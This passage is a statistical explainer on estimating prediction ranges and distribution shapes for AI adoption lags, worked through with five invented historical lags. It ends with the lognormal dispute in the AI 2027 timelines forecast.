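A forecasting model that runs many random simulations needs a whole distribution for the lag, and a Bayesian calculation gives one that agrees with the t interval. The unknowns are μ and σ, now the mean and standard deviation of log lags across technologies. The forecaster gives them a vague prior, updates it on the five analogues, and then predicts the lag of a sixth technology. That prediction becomes the prior for AI's lag, and it is more informative than the vague prior on μ and σ.

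The standard vague prior has a density proportional to 1/σ. It treats all values of μ alike and all values of log σ alike, so σ is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 1 and 2. Statisticians know it as the right Haar prior, or as Jeffreys' independence prior. After the update, a program can simulate AI's lag in three steps:

1. Draw a number c from a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom and set σ = 0.766 × √(4/c).
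2. Draw μ from a normal distribution with mean 2.328 and standard deviation σ/√5.
3. Draw the log lag from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and take its exponential.

The first two steps represent the uncertainty about the spread and the average, and the third represents the differences between technologies. Repeating the steps many times produces a distribution whose middle 90% runs from 1.7 to 61 years, the same range the formula gives. A shortcut is to draw one number T from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and compute the lag as 10.3 × exp(0.84 × T). In this distribution, AI's lag has about a 22% chance of being under 5 years, a 24% chance of being over 20, and a 50% chance of being between 5.5 and 19.

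The agreement with Fisher's interval is expected, because Tian and colleagues prove that with this prior the Bayesian prediction has exact coverage for a family of distributions that includes the normal and the lognormal. Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, credit earlier researchers with a more general result of this kind and look for priors that come close to exact coverage in models where it is impossible.

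Other priors that sound equally vague give different ranges. Jeffreys' general rule, another standard choice, gives a density proportional to 1/σ² in this model, as *Objective Priors* (2011) and Sweeting and Jewson explain. With the invented lags, the resulting 90% range is 2.3 to 47 years, and such ranges contain the next case about 85% of the time. A uniform prior on σ gives a range of 1 to 100 years, with coverage of about 95%. The upper end more than doubles, although neither prior contains any information about technology. With five analogues, the good coverage of the 1/σ prior is a strong reason to prefer it.

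### What the interval assumes

The 90% depends on two assumptions, that AI is exchangeable with the analogues and that the logs of the lags are roughly normal.

Exchangeable lags can be correlated. If all the log lags, including AI's, are normal and equally correlated with one another, the part they share cancels when the forecaster subtracts the analogues' average from AI's log lag, and coverage stays at 90%. Coverage falls when the analogues have something in common that AI lacks, because their average is then less reliable and their observed spread is too small. If the five analogues' log lags had a correlation of 0.5 with one another and none with AI's, a nominal 90% range would contain AI's lag only about 74% of the time.

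The logs must be normally distributed even when there is more data. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) makes this point about prediction intervals in general. A confidence interval for a mean depends less on normality, because the average of many cases is usually close to normal even when the cases themselves are not. A prediction interval is for a single case, which is drawn from the population's distribution, whatever its shape.

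Five cases are too few to show what that shape is. The Shapiro–Wilk test, a common check for normality, gives a statistic of 0.99 for the logs of the made-up lags and 0.87 for the raw lags, where 1 is a near-perfect fit. With five cases, the test rejects normality at the 5% level only when the statistic is below about 0.76, so it rejects neither scale, even though the raw scale allows AI to be in wide use before it is invented. The forecaster has to choose the log scale because lags can't be negative.

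The analogues also provide the least evidence about the ends of the range. There is about a 59% chance that none of five independent draws will fall in the slowest 5% or the fastest 5% of a distribution. The forecaster therefore usually has no observations there and extrapolates from the middle using the distribution's assumed shape.

Adding or removing one analogue can therefore move the upper end by decades. Without the 30-year technology, the invented set gives a range of 1.8 to 33 years. With a sixth technology that took 60 years, the range is 1.6 to 120 years, even though 60 was already inside the original range. The lower end hardly moves in either case, because a longer lag raises both the center and the spread, and these nearly cancel at the lower end.

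A forecaster who doesn't want to assume normal logs can use the min–max range instead, which still requires exchangeable cases.

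## Setting the range from the fastest and slowest analogue

For the invented lags of 4, 7, 9, 15 and 30 years, the min–max range runs from 4 to 30. The method needs no formula, and it can't produce a negative lag because each end is the lag of an actual case. Most people also find the range easier to discuss than a standard deviation, because someone who thinks 30 years is too long has to explain why AI will spread faster than one particular technology. The OECD has used earlier technologies in a similar way to set slow and fast scenarios for AI adoption.

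The forecaster still has to decide how likely AI's lag is to fall between the lags of the fastest and slowest analogues. With five analogues, a probability of 90% is much too high.

### How often the next case falls inside

Suppose that AI and the five analogues are exchangeable, and imagine putting all six lags in order from shortest to longest. AI is equally likely to take any of the six places. It falls below the analogues' range only if it is the fastest of the six, which has a probability of 1/6, and above the range only if it is the slowest, which also has a probability of 1/6. That leaves a probability of 4/6, or 67%, that it falls inside. With n analogues there are n + 1 places, and two of them are outside the range, so

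coverage = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

Coverage is 50% for three analogues and 82% for ten. It reaches 90% only at nineteen analogues and 95% at thirty-nine.

This result holds for any continuous distribution of lags, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume that the logs of the lags are normally distributed. It is also the same whether the lags are in years or logarithms, because taking logs doesn't change their order.

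The 67% is an average over many sets of five analogues, and individual ranges vary a lot. If the lags are independent, such a range spans at least 90% of all comparable lags only about 8% of the time, and less than half of them about 19% of the time. To be 95% sure of spanning at least 90% of comparable lags, a forecaster would need 46 analogues.

As with the t interval, coverage falls if the analogues share a cause that AI lacks. If the log lags of five analogues have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and none with AI's, the min–max range contains AI's lag about 47% of the time, compared with 74% for the t interval.

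Coverage depends on how many technologies the forecaster considered, so a range set by one fast and one slow historical case has no definite coverage until the forecaster reports that number. The range would contain the next case a third of the time if those two were the only candidates, and 90% of the time if they were the fastest and slowest of nineteen.

### Hill's assumption

The ordering argument gives a probability before anyone has looked up the lags. Once the forecaster knows that they are 4, 7, 9, 15 and 30 years, saying that AI's lag has a 1/6 chance of falling in each gap requires a further assumption. The statistician Bruce Hill (1968) proposed this assumption in *Posterior distribution of percentiles*, treating the next value as equally likely to fall in any gap between neighboring observations and counting the spaces below the smallest and above the largest as gaps.

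The difference matters when the data look odd. If the five lags had been 9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.3 and 9.4 years, Hill's assumption would give AI a 67% chance of taking between 9.0 and 9.4 years. Few people would accept that, because they know technologies differ by more than a few months. Hill (1989) explains in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference* that he meant the assumption for extremely vague prior knowledge about the shape of the distribution. He had proved that, when ties are impossible, no proper prior gives the assumption exactly, and he recommended it as an approximation. Lane and Sudderth later showed that no opponent can guarantee a loss for someone who bets according to it.

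In *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026) connect the assumption to conformal prediction, a family of methods that make prediction ranges without assuming a particular distribution. They then spread the probability evenly within each gap, which requires known outer limits. An adoption lag has a lower limit of zero but no upper limit, so a forecaster can't spread the probability evenly over the gap above 30 years.

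*On nonparametric predictive inference and objective Bayesianism* (Coolen, 2015) leaves unspecified how probability is spread within each gap, and reports a lower and an upper probability for each event. The chance that AI's lag exceeds 20 years includes all of the 1/6 probability in the gap above 30 years, and anywhere from none to all of the 1/6 in the gap from 15 to 30. It is therefore between 17% and 33%, and the t-distribution from the previous section gives 24%. The bounds are the same for a lag under 5 years, where the t-distribution gives 22%.

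Beyond the slowest analogue, the bounds become nearly useless. The probability of a lag over 40 years is between 0 and 17%, and the same bounds apply to a lag over 400 years. Durham University's *Nonparametric Predictive Inference* suggests that statisticians have paid little attention to Hill's assumption because so few conclusions follow from it alone. Interval probabilities make the assumption usable, and *Nonparametric predictive inference and interval probability* (Augustin and Coolen, 2004) proves that the resulting bounds are consistent with one another.

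Hill's assumption can be used with failures, but the t interval can't, because a failure has no adoption time to take the logarithm of. Suppose the list also included two technologies that never reached wide use. AI would then be equally likely to take any of eight places, three of which come after the 30-year technology. The probability that AI takes longer than 30 years or never reaches wide use is therefore 3/8, or about 38%. Coolen also describes a version, developed with Yan, for cases still in progress.

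### Why the median is inside more often

A popular rule gives a much higher probability for the same range. In *How to Measure Anything*, Douglas Hubbard says the median of a population has about a 94% chance of lying between the smallest and largest values in a random sample of five. Walker (2023), in *Hubbard's Rule of Five*, explains the rule using the binomial distribution, and the LessWrong post *what can you do with barely any data* also derives it. The median is outside the range only if all five cases are above it or all five are below it. Each case has a 1/2 chance of being above the median, so each of these outcomes has probability 1/32, for a total of 1/16. For n cases, the probability that the median is inside the range is 1 − (1/2)^(n−1).

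| Number of analogues | Next case is inside the range | Median is inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 94% |
| 10 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 19 | 90% | over 99.99% |

With five analogues, the range from the shortest to the longest lag is a 94% confidence interval for the median lag of all comparable technologies and a 67% prediction interval for AI's lag. The two figures are easy to confuse because they describe the same range.

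The LessWrong post also warns that no statistic is more sensitive to outliers than the minimum and maximum. A commenter adds that if outliers are rare, a few lucky trials can convince someone they understand the process. Adoption lags may well have this problem, because most lists of five technologies would miss one as slow as the stationary steam engine.

### Turning the ends into a 90% range

A forecaster who wants a 90% range can keep 4 and 30 years but assign them different percentiles. On average, 1/6 of a distribution's probability lies below the smallest of five independent draws, and 5/6 lies below the largest. *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates* (Strauss and Sadler, 1989) gives the general values for n draws from a uniform distribution, 1/(n + 1) and n/(n + 1). These apply to any continuous distribution, because the percentiles of its draws are uniformly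 distributed.

Suppose that the lags follow a lognormal distribution. The 1/6 and 5/6 points of a normal distribution are 0.967 standard deviations from its center, so the forecaster can find the 90% range in three steps:

1. Take the logs of 4 and 30, which are 1.386 and 3.401. Their midpoint is 2.394, which corresponds to 11 years.
2. Divide the distance between the logs by 2 × 0.967. This gives a standard deviation of 1.04.
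3. Go 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the midpoint and convert back to years.

The result is about 2 to 61 years, almost the same as the t interval of 1.7 to 61.

Treating 4 and 30 years as the 5% and 95% points gives a much narrower distribution. The standard deviation of the logs falls to 0.61, the chance of a lag over 30 years falls from 17% to 5%, and the chance of a lag over 61 years falls from 5% to about 0.25%. A planner would now ignore lags over 61 years, even though the historical evidence hasn't changed.

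The t interval is also close to the min–max range when both use the same probability. For a 67% range, the t formula gives 4.1 to 26 years, and its distribution puts about a 70% probability on the min–max range of 4 to 30 years. With two analogues the methods agree exactly, because Hill's assumption then follows from the normal model with the 1/σ prior. The methods therefore differ mainly in the probability that forecasters attach to the ends of the range, which is why a published min–max range labeled "90%" is usually too narrow.

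The repair isn't exact, because it assumes the minimum and maximum fall at their average percentiles. If the logs are normally distributed, the repaired range from five cases contains the next one about 86% of the time. The repair also ignores the middle cases. Bissiri and colleagues use every case, converting each rank r of n cases to the percentile r/(n + 1) and then to a position on the normal curve. A forecaster can do the same with the five lags and fit a straight line to their logs against these positions, which gives a 90% range of about 1.9 to 54 years.

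### Extending the range to an unknown endpoint

Paleontologists have a related problem. The oldest and youngest fossils of a species are almost never its first and last members, so the species probably lasted longer than the fossils show. Strauss and Sadler estimate how much longer by assuming fossil finds are spread evenly between two unknown endpoints. Applying their method to technologies means assuming lags are spread evenly between a shortest and a longest possible lag.

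Their simplest estimate extends the observed range at each end by the average gap between neighboring cases. The invented lags span 26 years with four gaps between them, so the average gap is 6.5 years and the estimated endpoints are −2.5 and 36.5 years. The lower endpoint is impossible because a lag can't be negative, the same problem the t interval in years had.

For an upper confidence limit, they add a multiple a of the observed range:

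a = (1 − p)^(−1/(n − 1)) − 1

Here p is the confidence level. For five cases and 95% confidence, a is the fourth root of 20, minus 1, or 1.115, so the longest possible lag is below 30 + 1.115 × 26 = 59 years. If we extend both ends and want 95% confidence in them jointly, the multiplier is 1.465 and the range is −34 to 68 years.

Gingerich and Uhen, who wanted to date the origin of whales, give a shorter derivation of Strauss and Sadler's limit in *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges*. One case fixes the end of the range that isn't being estimated. Each of the other n − 1 cases falls within the observed range with a probability equal to the observed length divided by the true length. The probability that they all do is this ratio raised to the power n − 1. Setting that probability equal to 0.05 and solving for the true length gives the limit. The true range could be up to 20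 times as long as the observed one with two cases, 4.5 times with three and 2.1 times with five.

Robson and Whitlock's 1964 method uses only the two largest cases. It estimates the endpoint by adding the gap between them to the largest case, which here gives 30 + 15 = 45 years. For a 95% limit, it adds 19 times that gap instead. If cases are evenly spread near the endpoint, the unseen gap between the largest case and the endpoint has the same distribution as the observed gap, and the chance that it is more than c times as long is 1/(1 + c), which is 5% when c is 19.

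The results depend heavily on whether the forecaster assumes that lags are evenly spread in years or in logs:

| Upper endpoint from the invented lags | Evenly spread in years | Evenly spread in logs |
|---|---|---|
| Strauss and Sadler, estimate | 36.5 years | 50 years |
| Strauss and Sadler, 95% limit | 59 years | 284 years |
| Robson and Whitlock, estimate | 45 years | 60 years |
| Robson and Whitlock, 95% limit | 315 years | 15.7 million years |

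The last figure is 30 doubled 19 times, because the last gap on the log scale is a factor of 2. The arithmetic is correct, but two lags provide little evidence about the longest possible lag.

Biologists run into similar disagreements. *Taxonomy and conservation of grassland earless dragons* used several of these methods to estimate whether an Australian lizard, last confidently sighted in 1969, was extinct by 2019. Robson and Whitlock's method put its extinction before 2019 for two versions of the sighting record, but Strauss and Sadler's method suggested, for at least one of those versions, that it still survived.

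Even spreading is an especially doubtful assumption for adoption lags because they usually become rarer as they get longer. It was reasonable for Strauss and Sadler's ammonites, which were collected carefully from uniform rock on an Antarctic island. Solow (2003), in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed*, warns that when finds thin out toward an endpoint, a confidence interval's true coverage can be far below its stated level. The method in *Adaptive Credible Intervals On Stratigraphic Ranges When Recovery Potential Is Unknown* estimates the thinning from the finds themselves, but five lags contain little information about how lags thin out.

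An endpoint of the range of possible lags is also a different quantity from AI's own lag. If the logs of the lags were evenly spread, then with n analogues, AI's log lag would exceed the largest analogue's by more than c times the observed log range with probability (1 + c)^(−(n − 1))/(n + 1). The 1/(n + 1) is the chance that AI is the slowest, and the other factor is the chance that, if so, it is slower by that much. Setting the whole probability to 5% for five analogues gives c = 0.35, and using the same extension at both ends gives a 90% prediction interval of about 2 to 61 years. The upper endpoint's 95% limit is much higher, at 284 years, because the endpoint has to exceed every possible lag.

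A finite endpoint makes sense when something in the world imposes one. A species eventually goes extinct, and a compulsory two-year approval process sets a minimum lag for a medical device. *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2014) covers cases in which natural upper bounds cut off the long tail of a distribution. No such bound is known for adoption lags, since a technology can take a century to spread or never spread at all. If a model includes only futures in which AI reaches wide use by 2100, a capability that arrives in 2030 has a maximum lag of 70 years, but that limit follows from the 2100 cutoff, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate it from analogues.

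### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in large datasets, such as the highest flood in a century. Its standard methods need far too much data to apply to the fastest and slowest of five technologies.

The block-maxima method divides a long record into equal blocks and keeps the largest value in each. A hydrologist with 50 years of daily river levels would reduce about 18,000 readings to 50 annual maxima, then fit a generalized extreme value distribution to them. Under broad conditions, the maxima of large blocks approach this type of distribution, however the daily readings are distributed. Its three parameters describe location, spread and tail heaviness.

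With the threshold method, the hydrologist keeps every reading above a high threshold and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to how far each one exceeds it. This distribution has only two parameters, and the method uses more of the data because a year with several floods contributes all of them. The threshold has to be high enough for the theory to apply and low enough to leave plenty of readings.

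Five analogues make one block, and its single maximum can't determine three parameters. With a threshold of 10 years, only two lags remain, exceeding it by 5 and 20 years. Fitting two parameters to these two values leaves no data to check the fit.

A simpler estimator shows how unstable the answer would be. In 1975 Bruce Hill proposed measuring how heavy a tail is by taking the ratio of each of the k largest values to the (k+1)th largest and averaging the logs of those ratios. The reciprocal of that average is the tail index, and a distribution has a finite mean only if its index is above 1. With the three longest invented lags, the index is 1.2. Including the fourth longest lowers it to 0.85, so a single 7-year lag changes the estimated mean from finite to infinite.

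An AI forecaster is also usually trying to predict a single draw from the distribution of lags, which may or may not be extreme, whereas an insurer may need to know how bad the worst of a thousand floods will be.

Extreme value theory does apply to one kind of lag, the time until the first of many possible adopters uses a technology, because that lag is the minimum of all their individual lags. Suppose the chance that an individual lag is shorter than t is close to b × t^k when t is small, where b and k are constants. If N adopters act independently, the chance that none has adopted by time t is (1 − b × t^k)^N, which is close to exp(−N × b × t^k) when N is large. The time to first adoption therefore approximately follows a Weibull distribution, one of the forms that the theory predicts for minima.

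The number of possible adopters then matters a great deal. Suppose individual firms' lags follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 0.8. The median lag until the first firm adopts is about 3 years with 10 firms, 1.4 years with 100 and 0.8 years with 1,000. Firms that share a regulator or a supplier don't act independently, so having more firms would probably shorten the lag by less than this. The calculation also doesn't estimate the lag until wide use, which depends on the thousands of firms that adopt later.

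### Comparing the two approaches

The min–max range depends only on the fastest and slowest cases. If the invented lags had been 4, 5, 6, 7 and 30 years, the range would still run from 4 to 30, even though most of the technologies would have spread much faster. The t interval would change from 1.7–61 years to about 1.2–49.

An outlier changes the repaired range and the t interval by a similar factor. Removing the 30-year technology roughly halves both upper ends, and adding a 60-year one roughly doubles them. The repair is most useful for ranges that someone else has published, because it needs only the two ends and the number of analogues.

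| | Min–max range | Repaired min–max range | t interval on logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from the five invented lags | 4 to 30 years | 2.0 to 61 years | 1.7 to 61 years |
| Assumptions | AI is exchangeable with the analogues | Exchangeable cases and roughly normal logs | Exchangeable cases and roughly normal logs |
| Coverage with five analogues | 67% | About 86% | 90% |
| Range without the 30-year case | 4 to 15 years | 2.1 to 28 years | 1.8 to 33 years |
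| Range with a 60-year case added | 4 to 60 years | 1.9 to 125 years | 1.6 to 120 years |
| Best use | A quick range with its true probability stated, or a list that includes failures | Widening a published range when the individual lags are missing | A full distribution for a simulation, or the risk of very long lags |

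## Choosing the shape of the distribution

A 90% range for AI's lag doesn't specify how likely each lag inside the range is, or how the other 10% of the probability is spread outside it. A simulation needs both, so the forecaster has to choose a distribution. The choice usually moves the median by only a few years, but it can change the probability of a very short or very long lag by a factor of ten or more.

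The table shows eight distributions based on the invented lags of 4, 7, 9, 15 and 30 years. The first four treat 4 and 30 years as absolute limits, and two of these, the triangular and PERT, also treat the middle lag, 9 years, as the most likely value. The next three treat 4 and 30 years as the 5% and 95% points, as a forecaster would after calling the min–max range a 90% interval. The last, the log-t, uses all five lags and is the distribution the t interval is calculated from.

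| Distribution | 5 years or less | Median | Over 20 years | Over 30 years | Over 61 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4% | 17 years | 38% | 0 | 0 |
| Triangular | 0.8% | 13.5 years | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| PERT | 2.6% | 11 years | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Log-uniform | 11% | 11 years | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Weibull | 8% | 14.5 years | 27% | 5% | 0.0004% |
| Gamma | 8% | 12.9 years | 21% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Lognormal | 10% | 11 years | 16% | 5% | 0.25% |
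| Log-t | 22% | 10.3 years | 24% | 13% | 5% |

The log-t makes a lag of 5 years or less nearly 30 times as likely as the triangular does. But most of the difference between the log-t and the lognormal comes from width. The wider lognormal behind the repaired min–max range almost matches the log-t, with a 23% chance of 5 years or less. The two differ substantially only at much longer lags. The log-t gives a 0.27% chance of a lag over 1,000 years, while the wide lognormal gives less than 0.001%. A forecaster therefore gains more from assigning the right probabilities to the end points than from deliberating over the distribution family.

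### Distributions with fixed ends

The uniform distribution gives every year in the range the same probability, so the chance of a lag below x is (x − 4)/26. It fits the wait for a bus that runs at regular intervals when the passenger arrives at a random moment. Adoption doesn't happen at regular intervals, and the uniform distribution puts 38% of the probability above 20 years, although only one of the five lags is that long.

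The triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the minimum a to the most likely value m, then falls in a straight line to the maximum b. For x between a and m, the chance of a lag under x is (x − a)²/((b − a)(m − a)), which is 1/130 for 5 years. This chance is small because the curve starts from zero at 4 years, even though one of the five analogues took exactly that long. PERT, which project planners often use, replaces the straight lines with a smooth curve whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6, here 11.7 years. The weight of 4 on m is a convention, and it leaves only a 5% chance of a lag over 20 years. Neither shape comes from any obvious process of adoption. Both fit a curve to judgments of a, m and b, and five lags hardly determine m.

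The log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a lag between 4 and 8 years is as likely as one between 15 and 30. If the lag must fall between a and b, the chance that it is below x is ln(x/a)/ln(b/a). This distribution suits a forecaster who doesn't know the lag's order of magnitude. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (2022) shows that a lognormal approaches this shape as its log standard deviation grows, so the log-uniform resembles a very wide lognormal cut off at a and b.

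All four have hard bounds, which are risky in a prior because no later evidence can undo them. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each lag by the probability of the evidence given that lag, so a lag that starts at zero probability stays there. Suppose a capability arrives in 2030 and has still not reached wide use in 2058. The uniform prior makes wide use certain within two years, while the lognormal in the table gives it a 20% chance and the log-t 9%. If 2060 also passes without wide use, the uniform prior gives no probability to any remaining lag, and the model can't produce a forecast. The lower bound is just as rigid, since the prior gives zero probability to a technology reaching wide use in three years.

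Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid probabilities of zero. A forecaster who prefers a bounded shape can follow it by giving that shape 70% of the probability and a wide lognormal the other 30%. With the wide lognormal described above, this leaves about 10% outside the range. That is still less than the figure from the ordering argument, but because it is above zero, evidence can change it.

### Yearly chances, stages and multiplying delays

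A forecaster can also choose a distribution by considering how the lag might arise. If wide use had the same chance of arriving each year, however long people had already waited, the lag would follow an exponential distribution. An exponential distribution with an average of 13 years gives a 7% chance of wide use within a year of the capability, which seems too high for anything that requires firms to reorganize.

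The total of several such waits follows a gamma distribution if the waits are independent and each has the same constant yearly chance of ending. For example, vendors might have to build products, then regulators approve them, then firms retrain their staff. The gamma's shape parameter equals the number of stages. No simple formula fits a gamma to two percentiles, but a computer search gives a shape of 3.07 and a scale of 4.69 for the table's version. That is roughly three stages averaging 4.7 years each.

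The Weibull distribution lets the yearly chance rise or fall steadily. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026), a study of Airbnb bookings, explains that if the shape number k is below 1, the event becomes less likely the longer it has failed to happen. If k is above 1, it becomes more likely. When a and b are the 5% and 95% points, k is 4.07/ln(b/a). Here k is 2.02, so the yearly chance grows almost in proportion to the time elapsed. This value might suit a technology whose price keeps falling, but it makes very long lags almost impossible.

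A lognormal arises when many independent factors multiply. Suppose adoption takes 5 years for an easy technology, twice as long if regulators have to approve it, and one and a half times as long if firms also have to replace old software. The lag is then 5 × 2 × 1.5 = 15 years. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, and by the central limit theorem the sum of many independent logarithms is close to normal. With only two or three factors, it may not be very close. The forecaster fits the lognormal to the two ends of a range in the same way as for the repaired min–max range, but divides the distance between the logs of the ends by 3.29 for a 90% range or 2.56 for an 80% range.

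The log-t assumes the same mechanism as the lognormal but also accounts for uncertainty in the center and spread, which the forecaster has to estimate. *Choosing the observational likelihood in state-space stock assessment models*, a fisheries paper, notes that the log-t approaches the lognormal as the degrees of freedom grow, which here happens as the forecaster adds analogues.

*Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) describes the t-distribution as strictly correct for predictions on the log scale, but treats the lognormal as a reasonable approximation. With five analogues, the approximation is safe only if the forecaster widens the lognormal.

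These distributions differ most in what they imply about a long wait. If 30 years have passed without wide use, the chance of waiting at least ten more is 9% under the table's Weibull, 34% under its lognormal and 67% under the log-t. The mechanisms can help a forecaster judge which distribution is most believable, but real adoption probably mixes all the mechanisms. For example, approval and retraining happen one after the other, while a shortage of skilled staff lengthens every stage at once.

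### Matching three numbers

Many forecasters have a middle value in mind as well as two ends. Suppose a forecaster's 5%, 50% and 95% points are 4, 9 and 30 years. A lognormal fitted to 4 and 30 has a median of 11, not 9, and other two-parameter distributions have the same problem. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, criticizes earlier work for fitting gamma distributions to three answers per person, because a gamma typically can't match all three. The survey used more flexible curves, with a shifted lognormal as the last resort.

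*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) fits a shifted log-logistic, a curve with three parameters, exactly to a median and two equally extreme percentiles. With a median of 9 years and percentiles at 4 and 30 years, the upper percentile is 21 years from the median and the lower is 5, a ratio of 4.2. The curve's lower limit is then 9 − 21/(4.2 − 1), or about 2.4 years, so a forecaster who uses it rules out any shorter lag, perhaps without noticing.

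An exact fit also reveals little about the tails. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* illustrates this with a normal, a t and a Cauchy distribution that have the same median and quartiles.

The same thing happens on the log scale. If the median lag is 10 years and half the probability lies between 6 and 16.7 years, the chance of a lag over 100 years is 0.1% for a lognormal, 1.1% for a log-t with five degrees of freedom and 7% for a log-Cauchy. That 2008 paper suggests also asking the expert for the 10th and 90th percentiles.

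Unfortunately, people find those questions harder. *Elicitation of Weibull priors* (2010) describes two experts who estimated the life of a component in French nuclear plants. Both gave a central value of 250 months, but one gave a range of 200 to 300 months and the other 100 to 500.

### Why simulated averages of a log-t never settle

The log-t has no finite average. In its formula, 10.3 × exp(0.84 × T), the lag grows exponentially as T rises, but with four degrees of freedom the chance of exceeding T falls only in proportion to 1/T⁴. The extreme lags become longer faster than they become rarer, so their contribution to the average has no limit. The lognormal in the table has a finite average of 13.2 years because the probability of extreme lags falls faster in a lognormal.

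A simulation will still print an average. In a run of 10,000 draws, there is a 56% chance that at least one lag exceeds a million years, and a single such draw adds at least 100 years to the average. A run without such a draw might give an average of 20 or 30 years. Adding more draws doesn't stabilize the average, because they bring in even more extreme values.

The problem also affects models that use speeds. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021), which uses the log-t to forecast customers' spending, notes that the log-t's density also rises steeply near zero. A few simulated lags are therefore implausibly short, and if the model converts lags to speeds by taking 1/lag, the average speed is infinite too.

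The simplest remedy is to report the median and other percentiles, which stabilize quickly. A drawback of medians is that adding them doesn't generally give the median of the total. For example, two independent, consecutive lags from the table's lognormal each have a median of 11 years, but the median of their total is about 24 years, not 22. The forecaster should therefore add the lags within each simulated run, then take the median of the totals.

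*Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling* instead cuts the distribution off at both ends. This makes the average finite, but its value then depends largely on the upper limit. The average is 14.6 years with an upper limit of 100 years, 20 with a limit of 1,000, and 75 with a limit of a million, while the median stays between 10.0 and 10.3. The choice of limit therefore needs a reason from outside the statistics. If a model only runs for 100 years, the forecaster can record longer lags as "not within 100 years" and report how often they occur. Another option is to average a quantity with natural limits, such as the discounted value of a benefit that starts when the technology reaches wide use.

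### Maximum entropy and the choice of scale

Some statisticians prefer to derive the shape from a rule called maximum entropy. From all the distributions consistent with the stated facts, they choose the one that is most spread out, as measured by −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, where f is the density. If the only facts are a lower and an upper limit, the result is a uniform distribution. If the quantity is positive and only its mean is known, the result is an exponential. If only the mean and variance are known and the quantity has no limits, the result is a normal.

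*Bayesian Method of Moments (BMOM) Analysis of Mean and Regression Models* uses the rule to predict a new observation. When σ is known, the prediction is a normal distribution with variance σ²(1 + 1/n), the same variance as in the derivation of the t interval, but without assuming that the data are normal. When σ is unknown, the distribution has thicker tails, which is broadly consistent with the log-t.

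However, the rule's answer depends on the scale used. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the lag is between 4 and 30 years. Maximum entropy gives a uniform distribution with a median of 17 years if applied to the lag in years, and a log-uniform distribution with a median of 11 years if applied to its logarithm. It gives a median lag of 7.1 years if applied to speed, defined as 1/lag. The same knowledge therefore gives a 4%, 11% or 23% chance, respectively, of a lag of 5 years or less. Likewise, a known mean and variance give a normal distribution if they describe the lag in years and a lognormal distribution if they describe its logarithm.

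A good argument for using logs here is that the log of a speed is the log of the lag with its sign reversed, so a forecaster gets the same answer from either. The result still depends on assumptions. Wang, Nott and colleagues (2016), in *Using history matching for prior choice*, point out that no prior is uninformative about every function of a parameter at once. In their example, a very wide normal prior on the log-odds of an event looks vague but puts most of its probability on the event being almost certain or almost impossible.

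Wang and colleagues recommend checking a prior's predictions against an expert's judgment. The expert lists some results that would be surprising and some that wouldn't, and the analyst looks for priors that agree with the list. For adoption lags, a forecaster might regard 3 months and 300 years as very surprising, and 6 and 25 years as ordinary. The log-t from the invented lags gives a 0.6% chance of a lag under 3 months and a 0.8% chance of one over 300 years. A forecaster who finds either figure too high has information beyond the five lags that can justify a thinner tail.

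### How much the data reveal about shape

Five lags are too few to identify the distribution family. If we fit each distribution by maximum likelihood, the invented lags are only 1.2 times as probable under the lognormal as under the gamma, and 1.4 times as probable as under the Weibull. Differences this small could easily come from chance.

Choosing the best fit can even be harmful. A log-uniform distribution over the exact range of the invented lags, 4 to 30 years, makes them more than five times as probable as the best lognormal does. It fits better because it puts no probability outside the observed range, but the next case falls outside such a range a third of the time.

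Large data sets help distinguish families of distributions mainly by their tails. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) compared the Weibull, gamma and lognormal on the weights of neural networks, where data are plentiful. The lognormal did poorly, but the gamma fitted the middle of the distribution almost as well as the Weibull, with a typical gap in log-likelihood of about 0.0002 per observation. With a gap that small, about 15,000 observations would be needed to make one family 20 times as probable as the other. The paper separated the two by testing whether a curve fitted to the middle also predicted the tail. Five technologies are too few to hold back a tail for such a test.

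The forecaster therefore has to choose on other grounds. The log-t is a sensible default when all the lags are available, and the wide lognormal is a sensible default when only the shortest and longest are. Both allow for lags outside the observed range, and the lognormal also has a finite average. Rerunning the model with a gamma distribution shows whether the conclusion depends on the tail.

### The dispute over lognormals in AI 2027

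The shape of the distributions was disputed in one of the best-known AI forecasts, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. *Timelines Forecast* estimated when an AI company would have a system that codes better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. It gave most inputs a lognormal distribution based on an 80% range, which puts the median at the geometric mean of the two ends. For example, Lifland's range for the time needed to make such a system cheap and fast enough was 1 to 48 months, which gives a median of 6.9 months but an average of about 22.

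The argument was about the doubling time of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The model used one lognormal for the doubling time in early 2025, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. It used another for the doubling time after AI had mastered RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, with a range of 0.5 to 18 months.

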